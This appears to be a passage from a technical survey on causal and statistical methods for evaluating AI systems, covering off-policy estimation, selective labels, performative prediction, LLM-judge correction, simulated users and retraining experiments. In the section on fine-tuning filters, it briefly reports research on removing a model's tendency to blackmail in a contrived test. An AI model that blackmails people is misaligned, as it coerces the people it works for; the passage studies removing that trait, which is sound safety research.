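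Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of a pool of other models, using human verdicts on older models' answers and an automated judge's scores for GPT-4's. Weighting alone missed the true win rate by an average of 41 percentage points, and the doubly robust estimator missed it by 8.8. Correcting the judge's average error without weights missed it by 8.6 points, so the weights added little or nothing to the doubly robust estimator's accuracy.

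Their own method was off by 4.9 points. It turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to human verdicts on answers that resemble GPT-4's, so it doesn't need identical answers. For this to work, the older models' answers must cover the same range of meanings as GPT-4's, and the judge must make similar errors on similar answers. The second condition could fail for two solutions to a maths problem that differ in one digit, because their embeddings may be almost the same even though only one solution is right.

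The size of the improvement also depends on the embedding. With a simple embedding based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator was off by 2.3 points and the new method by 1.3.

### Long runs and multiplying ratios

An agent, such as a program that fixes software bugs, takes many actions in sequence, so the weight for a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

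Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of those steps, and the new one would always choose the first. Only one run in 1,048,576 would match the new policy throughout. A log of 100,000 runs would have about a 9% chance of containing a match, and without one the inverse-propensity estimate is zero, however good the new policy is. A doubly robust estimate would then depend entirely on the outcome model. The health-coaching researchers avoided multiplying probabilities across turns by evaluating one turn at a time, but this leaves out how a reply changes the rest of the conversation.

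Another shortcut is to replay a logged run with a different model's recorded output inserted at some step, assuming that everything afterwards would have stayed the same. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption in *The Replay Gap*, using two small language models working on software bugs. Gonuguntla rebuilt the agent's working environment as it was partway through a recorded run, then let the other model take over. In control runs, the original model continued from the same point.

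After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged states were still valid. About three quarters of these switches changed the next action, compared with 35% of control runs for one model and 6% for the other. Gonuguntla also predicted each switch's result from the new model's own logged run on the same task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual result was a success, while predicting failure every time would have been right in two of them.

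Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the original models solved at most 3% of the tasks. But the mismatch between logged and actual states doesn't depend on whether a model solves the task. Restarting runs from the same point, as Gonuguntla did, avoids the mismatch but requires a new run for every comparison.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Sometimes the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether they will return, and a bank must make a loan before it can learn whether the applicant will repay it. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

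D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while working on small loans. A lender can check its repayment records to see whether an AI system would have been right to refuse loans that human officers approved, but it has no such records for loans that the AI would have approved and the officers refused.

Weighting approved applicants to represent similar refused ones requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. Both are doubtful in the courts, because some defendants may be ineligible for bail, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes, and judges may respond to factors that nobody records.

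Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, calculated how much unrecorded differences between refused and funded applicants could affect the estimated accuracy of a credit score at a large Australian bank. The score's mean squared error was 0.143 if refused applicants would default as often as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics. If they might default up to twice as often, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182. The score was also less accurate for poorer applicants, and that conclusion holds unless refused applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded characteristics.

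A lender can obtain some of the missing outcomes by randomising decisions near its threshold. Suppose it approves a random 100 of the 2,000 applicants who fall just short, and 12 default. The estimated default rate for the whole group is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 18%. This assumes that the lender chooses at random and that whether applicants accept the loans does not depend on their risk. The estimate does not cover applicants far below the threshold, and the lender bears the cost of any extra defaults. A court would face a harder choice, because it would have to release people whom judges wanted to detain.

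Courts may already have a less direct source of randomness if they assign cases to judges by lot. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 20% of those released, or 18% of all the judge's defendants, fail to return. The 10% who were detained might all have returned or all have failed to, so the overall rate if everyone were released lies between 18% and 28%. If a strict judge releases 60% and 10% of those fail to return, the range is 6% to 46%. Random assignment makes the two judges' cases comparable, so the narrower range applies to both. But this requires that judges affect defendants' behaviour only through the decision to release them. If the lenient judge also orders electronic tagging, the comparison is no longer valid.

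Researchers can also randomise whether decision makers see an AI system's advice. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, and officers without advice approve 540 people who repay, while officers with advice approve 600. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would repay a loan, but random assignment makes the number equal on average. The officers with advice must therefore have refused about 60 fewer good payers. This lets researchers compare the groups on both kinds of mistake, refusing people who would repay and approving people who don't, without knowing the total number of good payers. The calculation assumes that a loan has the same result however the officer reached the decision, and that one applicant's loan doesn't affect another's repayment.

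*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with a pretrial risk score. The score's recommendations did not make judges' cash-bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model made the decisions worse.

For an AI system acting alone, this kind of trial gives only a range. Suppose the AI would approve 8% of applicants whom officers refused. Its error rate on these cases could be anywhere from 8 percentage points higher than the officers', if all these applicants would default, to 8 points lower, if all would repay. D'Amour explains how combining both groups in the trial can narrow this range.

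### Forecasts that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when people's response to it changes the outcome. A model that makes such predictions can look accurate because of the harm it causes, even if everyone's outcome is visible.

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 severely ill patients and 1,000 mildly ill ones. It has always treated everyone, and it trains a model on its records to predict survival.

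| | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 90% | 85% | 90% |

The hospital now treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%, believing that treatment is wasted on the rest. Survival among the severely ill falls from 40% to 10%, or 300 more deaths. Yet the model appears to improve. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting survival, the model was right for 600 severely ill patients and 900 mildly ill ones before the change, or 75% overall. Afterwards it is right for 900 patients in each group, or 90%.

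An attentive analyst would notice that the model forecast 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survived. But retraining the model on the new records would lower the forecast to 10%, which would match the outcomes exactly and would seem to confirm that treating severely ill patients is pointless. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) warns of models like this one.

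Retraining can also degrade a model whose warnings prevent the outcomes it predicts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulated an alarm that prompted staff to help high-risk people. Outcomes improved, so those people appeared low-risk in the new data. A model retrained on these data underestimated their risk, and outcomes got worse again.

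The hospital predicted survival under its existing practice when it should have estimated how treatment would change survival. Modelling the decision as a treatment means estimating survival with and without treatment for each kind of patient. Treatment raises survival by 30 percentage points for the severely ill and 5 for the mildly ill, so the hospital was withholding it from the patients who would have benefited most.

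The hospital's records may not be enough to estimate these effects. All severely ill patients received treatment before the change and none did afterwards, so neither period has both treated and untreated patients in this group. Comparing the two periods gives the right answer only if nothing else that affects survival changed. Randomising treatment for patients with forecasts near 50% would provide a valid comparison for those patients, if doctors followed the assignment. It would be ethically defensible only if doctors were unsure whether treatment helped, or if there wasn't enough of it for everyone.

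Boeken and colleagues show that, without randomising whether the model is in use, its effect on outcomes cannot in general be identified from data collected only before or only after deployment. They propose measuring additional variables in both periods that capture everything through which the model affects the outcome. At the hospital, treatment might be enough. Survival without the model could then be calculated from treatment decisions before deployment and outcomes afterwards:

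E[Y | x, no model] = Σₐ P(A = a | x, no model) E[Y | x, a, model]

Since the hospital used to treat all severely ill patients, the formula uses the survival rate of those who still receive treatment after deployment. Such patients exist only if doctors sometimes override the model. If doctors override it for patients who look stronger in ways the records omit, perhaps 60% of those patients survive. The formula would then put survival without the model at 60%, when the true rate was 40%.

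## Combining experiments, logs and simulated outputs

Data fusion means learning an effect from data that cover different populations, periods or study designs. Combining the hypothetical hospital's records from before and after deployment is one example. An AI company may have several sources of data relevant to one decision, such as a small randomised trial, a large usage log, and new outputs from rerunning models on old requests.

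Sometimes no single source identifies the effect, for instance when a trial took place at one firm and the decision concerns another. In other cases the trial identifies the effect but is too small to estimate it precisely, and a log could reduce the error. Jung and Yang (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* that most methods for carrying an effect to a new population don't address this lack of precision.

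### Applying a trial's result to different users

Suppose a trial finds that a coding assistant saves 10 minutes on each debugging task and 2 minutes on each task that adds a feature. In the trial, 80% of tasks were debugging, so the average saving was 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 minutes. At a second firm, only 40% of tasks are debugging, so the average saving there would be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 minutes.

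The conditions under which such a calculation is valid are called transportability conditions. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016) express them with selection diagrams in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*. These diagrams have an arrow from each cause to its effects, plus a node S that points to every variable whose distribution or mechanism may differ between the two populations. Here S points to the type of task but not to the time a task takes, which amounts to assuming that the assistant works equally well at both firms on tasks of the same type.

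With a for the treatment, z for the type of task and an asterisk for the second firm, the transport formula is

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | do(a), z) P*(z)

The derivation starts by splitting the left-hand side by type of task, which gives Σ_z P*(y | do(a), z) P*(z | do(a)). The first factor equals P(y | do(a), z) from the trial, because the firms differ only in their tasks. The second factor equals P*(z), because having the assistant doesn't change which tasks people get. The second firm can therefore do the calculation from the trial's results and its own task list, before giving anyone the assistant.

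The same numbers can give a different answer under a different diagram. Suppose the two firms do identical work, but the second files many of its bug fixes as features. The effect at the second firm is still 8.4 minutes, and reweighting by label would wrongly change it to 5.2. Bareinboim and Pearl make the same point with an example in which language skills stand in for age. Choosing between the two answers requires knowing how the firms label their work.

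The formula also changes if the treatment affects z. Suppose users in the trial tested 80% of the code the assistant wrote, and 90% of tested code worked, compared with 60% of untested code. The overall success rate was 84%. Some staff at the second firm already use the assistant but test only half of its code, so the estimate for that firm is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%. The weights are now P*(z | a), the proportions of tested and untested code among people at the second firm who have the assistant.

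This calculation fails if skilled programmers both test more and get better code from the assistant, because the 90% then partly reflects their skill. Bareinboim and Pearl give a diagram with this kind of hidden common cause where no formula recovers the effect, however large the samples. They also describe a procedure that, for any selection diagram, either derives a transport formula or shows that none exists.

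The diagram has to come from knowledge of the two settings, since the procedure can't supply it. If the vendor has updated the model since the trial, S also points directly to the outcome, and the trial's effects may no longer apply to any type of task. Chou and colleagues, who wrote up a 2026 roundtable of company and academic researchers, list the user population, the state of the product and the model version among the things that determine whether an old result still applies. They broadly agreed that such records are valuable, but disagreed about how much structure to impose on the people filling them in.

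As with the two-week test of a coding agent, reweighting can't recover the effect on code migrations if the trial included no migrations. Suppose the second firm's mix becomes 30% debugging, 40% features and 30% migration. The average saving is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3m = 3.8 + 0.3m minutes, where m is the unknown saving on a migration task. If the assistant adds 20 minutes to each migration, the average saving is −2.2 minutes, and if it saves an hour on each, the average is 21.8 minutes. A larger trial of debugging and feature work would not narrow this range.

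### A log, a small experiment and a simulator

When users choose their own AI model, whatever drives the choice may also affect how they judge the answer. Jin and Syrgkanis represent this with a graph of five variables. X is the request and its recorded context, U is a hidden state of the user, A is the model, M is its output, and Y is the outcome, such as the user's rating. U influences both A and Y, which makes it a confounder. They assume that A affects Y only through M, and that U does not directly affect M, since a model given the same input should produce the same mix of outputs whoever is asking.

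Comparing ratings of identical outputs doesn't remove this confounding. In the invented example below, half the readers are in a hurry and half are thorough. One model writes short summaries and another writes long ones. Eighty percent of the hurried readers choose the first model, and eighty percent of the thorough readers choose the second.

| | Short summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by hurried readers | 0.90 | 0.80 |
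| Rating by thorough readers | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average over all readers | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average in the log | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The short summary does best in the log because most of the people who rated it were in a hurry (0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82). Readers as a whole would prefer the long one.

Jin and Syrgkanis separate the question of what a model writes from the question of how people rate it. A simulator reruns each model on stored requests to see what it writes. A small experiment assigns models at random, so that typical users rate each output. If r*(x, m) is the average rating in the experiment of output m for request x, the value of model a on that request is

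q(x, a) = Σ_m p_sim(m | x, a) r*(x, m)

where p_sim is the simulator's distribution of outputs. A model that gave the article a short summary 30% of the time and a long one 70% of the time would score 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.735.

The result rests on five assumptions, shown here with examples of how each could fail.

| | Requirement | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The experiment assigns models at random | Users switch back to their usual model |
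| A2 | The simulator produces the outputs that users would get, and the experiment covers them | The vendor has updated the model |
| A3 | A given user would rate a given output the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment | People are kinder to a model they chose |
| A4 | U does not affect the output, given the request and the model | The chatbot draws on earlier chats that the log omits |
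| A5 | The experiment's requests come from the population of interest | The experiment included only paying customers |

In the experiment, A1 makes the model independent of U, given X, and A4 makes the output independent of U, given X and the model. Together, these make U jointly independent of the model and the output, given X, so the people who rate any output are a fair sample of those who make that request. By A3, the same average ratings would apply if everyone had model a. By A2, the simulator supplies the outputs that everyone would then receive, which gives the formula for q(x, a). Averaging over the experiment's requests gives the model's overall value, and A5 makes this the average the company wants. The proof doesn't use the log, so confounding in the log can't invalidate it.

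The simulator isn't strictly necessary for overall averages either. The theorem covers only models that were in the experiment, and random assignment already identifies each model's average rating. The simulator mainly makes the estimates more precise, because one rating of a summary can inform the estimate for every model that writes something similar. The log can reduce the error further, for example by showing which features of a summary tend to accompany high ratings.

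### When the log helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six estimators on summaries that 20 systems had written of 48 news articles. An AI judge had scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four types of user weighted those scores differently. The researchers built both the logs and the experiments by resampling these summaries. The user's type influenced the choice of system in the logs but not in the experiments. Each estimator recommended a system for articles that were not in its data. The regret of a recommendation is the best system's score minus the recommended system's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

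| Log entries | Randomised labels | Regret, experiment alone | Regret, log alone | Regret, best method using the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised labels, but the experiment alone did slightly better once there were 200. This is weak evidence for combining the two, because with 2,000 entries the confounded log alone did as well as any combination. The confounding that the researchers built in therefore apparently did little harm to recommendations. The differences may also be partly noise, since the experiment-only method's regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in another that differed only in the size of the log, which that method ignores.

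Their second benchmark used stored patches for real software bugs, with 2,000 log entries and 100 randomised labels. Each patch's score depended on whether it fixed the bug, how large and localised it was, and how closely it addressed the issue. When fixing the bug carried no weight, the best approach used the log only to learn a compact description of patches, then used the experiment to learn how that description related to the score. Its regret was 0.0039 lower than the better of two methods that used the log's outcomes. When fixing the bug carried full weight, its regret was 0.0415 higher. The ranking switched at a weight of about 0.25. The description was based on statistics such as patch size, which are a poor guide to whether a patch works.

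Neither benchmark shows how often A1 to A5 hold in a real product, because the researchers designed the process that generated the data. Jin and Syrgkanis also acknowledge that A4 generally fails in multi-turn conversations. A hurried user may send curt follow-ups, which change what the model writes next. The simulator can rerun the opening request, but it can't recover how that user would have replied to a different answer.

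### Choosing how much weight to give the log

The method with the best average rank in the summarisation benchmark was cross-validated pooling, which comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. Suppose we want the average outcome without treatment. A trial's control group gives one average, Ȳ_exp, and a larger group that nobody randomised gives another, Ȳ_obs. The pooled estimate is

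θ̂(λ) = (1 − λ)Ȳ_exp + λȲ_obs

with λ between 0 and 1. If the trial's average has variance v, and the observational average has bias b and negligible variance, the expected squared error is (1 − λ)²v + λ²b². This is smallest at λ = v / (v + b²). With v = 4 and b = 1, the best weight on the observational data is 0.8, and the typical error falls from 2 to about 0.9. With b = 6, the best weight is only 0.1.

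Since b is unknown, Yang and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the trial into parts, hold one out, and combine the rest with the observational data using many values of λ. They compare each result with the average in the held-out part, repeat this for every part, and keep the λ with the smallest average error.

One illustration of the method uses the job-training data that LaLonde used. The 260 men in the trial's control group earned about $4,600 on average, compared with $21,600 for 2,490 men from a national survey. Cross-validation gave the survey data a weight at or near zero, but the average weight rose to 0.77 after adjustment for the men's characteristics.

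The key assumption in pooling is that the trial is valid. The log can be confounded, but giving a biased log any positive weight biases the estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that, however biased the log, the squared error shrinks in proportion to one over the size of the trial, the best rate a trial alone can achieve. Pooling still may not improve the estimate in any particular case. If the trial's average is uncertain by 2 points, cross-validation can't reliably tell a bias of 1 point from no bias.

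### Many AI ratings and a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. AI developers use it to correct AI judges. For an average, the estimate is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

The first term is the judge's average score f over N answers that no person has rated. The second is the judge's average error on n answers that people have also rated, where Y is the human rating.

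In a hypothetical example, an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The judge and human raters both assess another 200 answers, of which the judge passes 164 and the humans pass 144. The judge's pass rate on these is 10 percentage points higher than the humans', so the corrected pass rate for the 10,000 answers is 70%. If the judge and the humans disagreed about 30 of the 200 answers, the 95% interval is 70% ± 5.2 points. The human ratings alone would give 72% ± 6.2 points. The judge's ratings alone would give 80% ± 0.8 points, a much narrower interval that is probably wrong because it ignores the judge's bias. Adding the 10,000 automated ratings to the human ones improves precision about as much as adding 80 more human ratings would.

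The key assumption is that the answers with human ratings come from the same population as the rest. A team that sends only suspicious answers to human raters violates this assumption. The judge must also be independent of the labelled data. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that intervals become too narrow if analysts train a predictor on the same examples they use to correct it. A poor judge only leaves the interval wide.

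When an AI judge compares two versions of a system, its scores for each version need a separate correction, because subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference unchanged. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a plain-writing mode on 60 items. The judge scores the mode 0.08 points lower out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so it seems to make no difference. But the judge favours long answers, and plain writing is shorter. Correcting for this bias with human ratings shows that the mode helps. If the human raters had also favoured long answers, the correction would have preserved that bias.

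Another correction estimates how often the judge passes answers that people would pass and fails answers that people would fail, then solves for the true pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search engines, where people rate individual documents but the measure of quality describes all the results for a query.

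Jung and Yang use the same idea to combine a trial with a confounded log. They use the log to predict how much each kind of person benefits, then compare the average prediction in the log with the average in the trial. If both contain the same mix of people, these averages differ only by chance, however wrong the predictions are. Adding a multiple of the difference to the trial's estimate therefore introduces no bias, and it can reduce error, for instance if the trial happened to recruit too many people who benefit a lot. The gain is small unless benefits vary considerably between people, so Jung and Yang also use the log to improve the trial's own adjustment for measured characteristics. If the log and the trial cover different mixes of people, the log needs reweighting, and errors in the weights can introduce bias.

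### Short-term measures and simulated users

Trials often end before the outcome that matters can be measured. The surrogate index uses observational data to estimate how short-term measures relate to a long-term outcome, then applies that relationship to the short-term results of a trial. Suppose that, in a company's log, 70% of customers who use a product frequently in their first month still subscribe a year later, compared with 30% of the rest. If a new version raises the share of frequent users from 40% to 50% in a four-week trial, the index predicts that the share of customers still subscribed after a year will rise from 46% to 50%.

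This requires surrogacy, meaning that the new version affects subscriptions only through the short-term measure. It also requires comparability, meaning that the relationship between the short-term measure and subscriptions is the same in the log and the trial. Surrogacy would fail if the new version increased use by sending constant notifications that annoyed people into cancelling later.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, apply the same logic to simulated users. Some organisations ask a language model to respond as a customer would to two versions of a product. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, treat the model's response as the short-term measure and the human response as the outcome to predict. They first learn a calibration function from data that contain both:

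μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

where Y is the human outcome and Y* the model's response. The estimated effect is the average of μ among simulated users who got the new version, minus its average among those who got the old one. The model doesn't have to behave like a person, since calibration can correct differences in scale. But once we know the model's response and the user's characteristics, knowing which version the user saw must not help to predict the human outcome.

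One test of calibrating simulated outputs used headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of these, one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real visitors, phrasing the headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. Predictions from the language model GPT-4o-mini, averaged over ten per headline, showed a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. Calibration with two flexible machine-learning methods increased the estimated fall to 0.079 and 0.072 points.

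The remaining gap is within sampling error, as Persson and colleagues say, but the better calibrated estimate still recovered only about 68% of the human effect. A 95% interval for the gap extends to about 0.10 points, so the data don't rule out that calibration missed most of the effect. The model might also have seen the headlines in training, but when Persson and colleagues gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, it did not reproduce the rest. Memorised headlines are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the model could still have read articles about what worked at Upworthy.

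For treatments it has already tried on people, a company can test surrogacy by checking whether the calibrated predictions match the human averages in each group. Passing this test doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment, which may affect people in ways the model doesn't capture. Persson and colleagues conclude that tests on language models are "correct only by assumption", and recommend considering a small human pilot of the new treatment.

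### What the roundtable disputed

At the 2026 roundtable, several authors endorsed validating synthetic evidence for its intended use, and nobody objected strongly. Screening ideas only requires separating promising ones from hopeless ones, but a launch decision requires estimates of how large the benefits and harms will be. The uncalibrated Upworthy predictions got the direction right, so they might be good enough for screening, but not for estimating how many clicks a headline would lose.

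Chou and colleagues recommend running live tests on a random sample of the ideas that a screening model rejects. Otherwise a company sees results only for the ideas the model accepted, much as a lender sees repayments only on the loans it made. They also recommend comparing predicted effects with experimental results that were withheld from the model. A model can predict individual answers and still miss some experimental effects. In one dataset they cite, simulated versions of particular people predicted those people's answers better than chance but reproduced only some of the effects found in the real people.

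Researchers have disagreed about whether synthetic evidence can replace live experiments. The case for it is strongest when tests on real users would be slow, expensive or dangerous, but mistakes are often serious in those same situations. Developers of self-driving cars use simulation to avoid exposing people to risk, but if the simulator omits a rare road situation, they can't learn from it that the car would crash fatally there.

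## Changing the training data and retraining

A company can't send a customer back to last month to try a different version of its product. A developer can do something close to that with a model, by restoring a copy saved partway through training, changing the data that comes next and training again. A deliberate change of this kind, made to see how the resulting model differs, is a training intervention. The developer decides which run gets the edit, so nothing confounds the comparison, and both runs can have the same starting point, settings and order of data. As in the flattery example, the estimand is an average over runs:

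E[Y(edited data)] − E[Y(original data)]

The main obstacle is cost. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could afford only one run per experiment. Most researchers cut costs further by using small models or retraining over a short stretch of data. Outsiders also need the training data in its original order, saved copies of the model (checkpoints) and the internal state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters). The leading companies publish almost none of this, so much of the research uses OLMo, a family of fully open models.

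Even a well-funded experiment can mislead if the edit changes more than the researcher intended. For example, deleting every document about a topic also changes how often thousands of words occur, and the model trains on other text in place of the deleted documents.

### Rewriting a short stretch of training

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for such experiments and tries it on OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first step is to choose test items. In one experiment, these were facts the model had only just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model had answered them wrongly at every earlier checkpoint, but answered them correctly at this one and for thousands of training steps afterwards.

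They then search the training data between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that match those items, which in this case means documents that mention both France and Paris. They replace the matching documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length. Finally, they return to the previous checkpoint and train separately on the edited data and the original data, repeating each condition three or five times.

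Retraining on the original data is worthwhile even though the original run already exists, because runs on identical data came out differently. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to the way training is split across many processors. In a later experiment with exam-style questions, they again chose questions that the original run had just learned. Repeat runs on the same data answered only 78% to 90% of these correctly, and they answered 12% to 21% of the questions that the original run had not yet learned. If Nadkarni and colleagues had compared the edited runs with the original one, they would have mistaken these differences for effects of the edit.

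Many observational studies have found that models know a fact better when its two terms appear together more often in the training data. Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of that stretch of training data, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, so co-occurrence does matter. But accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. If the model had learned these facts entirely from recent co-occurrences, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline.

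Replacing every document that mentioned either term suppressed learning completely, but those documents made up 17% to 44% of the total. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the suppression was not due to general damage to the model. In the opposite experiment, moving co-occurrences from the next stretch into this one made the model learn many, but not all, of the facts early.

The remaining accuracy has several possible causes. The model may have half-learned a fact from earlier data, or combined documents, such as one that puts the Louvre in Paris and another that puts Paris in France. Searching for two words also misses documents that use other names. Because the experiment covers only a short, early stretch of training, it can't show how much co-occurrences contribute over a whole run. Nadkarni and colleagues cite an earlier study that removed co-occurrences from an entire dataset,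 but this meant deleting 30% of the data, which makes side effects much more likely.

Many exam questions have no obvious pair of terms to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search engines to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. The table gives accuracy before and after they replaced the documents found by keyword search.

| Question set | Model size | Original data | Edited data | Baseline |
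|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 27.6% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 25.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 25.0% |

A search method based on meaning instead of keywords had smaller effects. On MMLU, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 3.8 points. The standard error is about 1.7 points, and with three runs per condition the drop could easily be due to chance. The search may also have missed the relevant documents, so a small effect doesn't show that they are unimportant. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to check samples of the highest-ranked documents, and it classified between 10% and 61% of them as containing enough information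 to answer the question, depending on the question set and the search method.

Their experiment on gender bias used a much lighter edit. Each test sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, and the model must work out whom the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues chose sentences that the model understood only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. They then swapped "he" and "she" in training documents that mentioned those professions, changing less than 1% of the words. The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both male- and female-stereotyped professions, and it shrank more in the smaller model. Because they swapped every "he" and "she" in a document, whether or not it referred to the profession, the experiment shows that the pronouns around a profession matter but doesn't show which of those pronouns are responsible.

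### Dropping an example or replacing it

Whether a set of training examples caused a behaviour depends on what the model would have seen instead. Engels and Nanda (2026) encountered this problem in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, which studies fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from example prompts and responses. Another model, called the teacher, often writes the responses.

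The goal was to remove unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove these traits, but keeping the prompts and having a different teacher write the responses did. A developer who tried only deletion would have concluded that the examples were harmless.

Both results can be correct because they are effects of different treatments. Perhaps the remaining examples carried the same trait, so deleting a few made little difference, while new responses taught the model to do something else. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data transmit these traits.

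### Selecting a property or imposing it

Researchers who can't retrain a model often compare existing datasets, for example to see whether models do better on a task when their training data contain more examples of it. But datasets with more examples of one kind usually differ in other ways too. Suppose half of a set of artificial languages are simple and half are complex, and the simple ones seldom use a particular symbol. The table gives invented figures for a model's error in predicting that symbol.

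| | Symbol is rare in the data | Symbol is common in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Error on simple languages | 2 | 1 |
| Error on complex languages | 6 | 4 |
| Share of simple languages among naturally occurring datasets | 90% | 10% |
| Average error, selecting datasets | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Average error, imposing the frequency | 4.0 | 2.5 |

More examples reduce the error for both kinds of language. Yet if we select datasets in which the symbol is already common, we mostly get complex languages, and more examples seem to do harm. With a for the language, D for the dataset, P for the set of datasets with the property and M for the error, the two averages are:

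E[M | D ∈ P] = Σₐ E[M | a, D ∈ P] P(a | D ∈ P)

E[M | do(D ∈ P)] = Σₐ E[M | a, D ∈ P] P(a)

Selecting and imposing differ only in how they weight the languages. Selecting uses the mix of languages that tend to produce such datasets, while imposing keeps the original mix, as the adjustment formula does.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, ran this comparison using probabilistic automata, simple machines that produce strings of symbols by moving at random between states. Researchers using these machines know exactly what a model trained on the strings should learn. To set a frequency, they calculated how likely each state was to produce a given number of further occurrences before the string ended. They then used these probabilities to steer the random moves so that the dataset contained exactly the number they wanted.

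Forcing a symbol to occur more often in datasets generated by automata with 50 states and 10 symbols reduced the model's error on that symbol. Across datasets generated without this constraint, error rose with the number of occurrences up to about 250, then fell. Few automata naturally produced datasets with so few occurrences, and those that did were easier to learn.

In another experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used an automaton with a branch that produced strings with an odd number of b's. Theory predicts that this pattern is hard for transformers, the usual architecture for language models, to learn. Making the branch more likely would also have changed the typical length of the strings, so they set the number of times it occurred instead. With more examples, the error of the LSTM, an older type of network, kept falling until it was about a tenth of the transformer's. The transformer's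 error levelled off, so a shortage of examples was probably not its only problem. They reported the best of ten runs for each architecture, so the comparison shows what each can achieve rather than its average performance.

Even when researchers directly set one property of the training data, other properties can change with it. For example, if the number of strings is fixed, a dataset with more of one symbol must have longer strings or fewer of the other symbols. In ordinary text, where nobody knows the process that produced the data, changing only how often a task appears is even harder.

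### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced the compute needed for retraining by combining ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, 3.7 billion (1.8%) of which they had changed, and compared it with an existing OLMo model trained without the changes.

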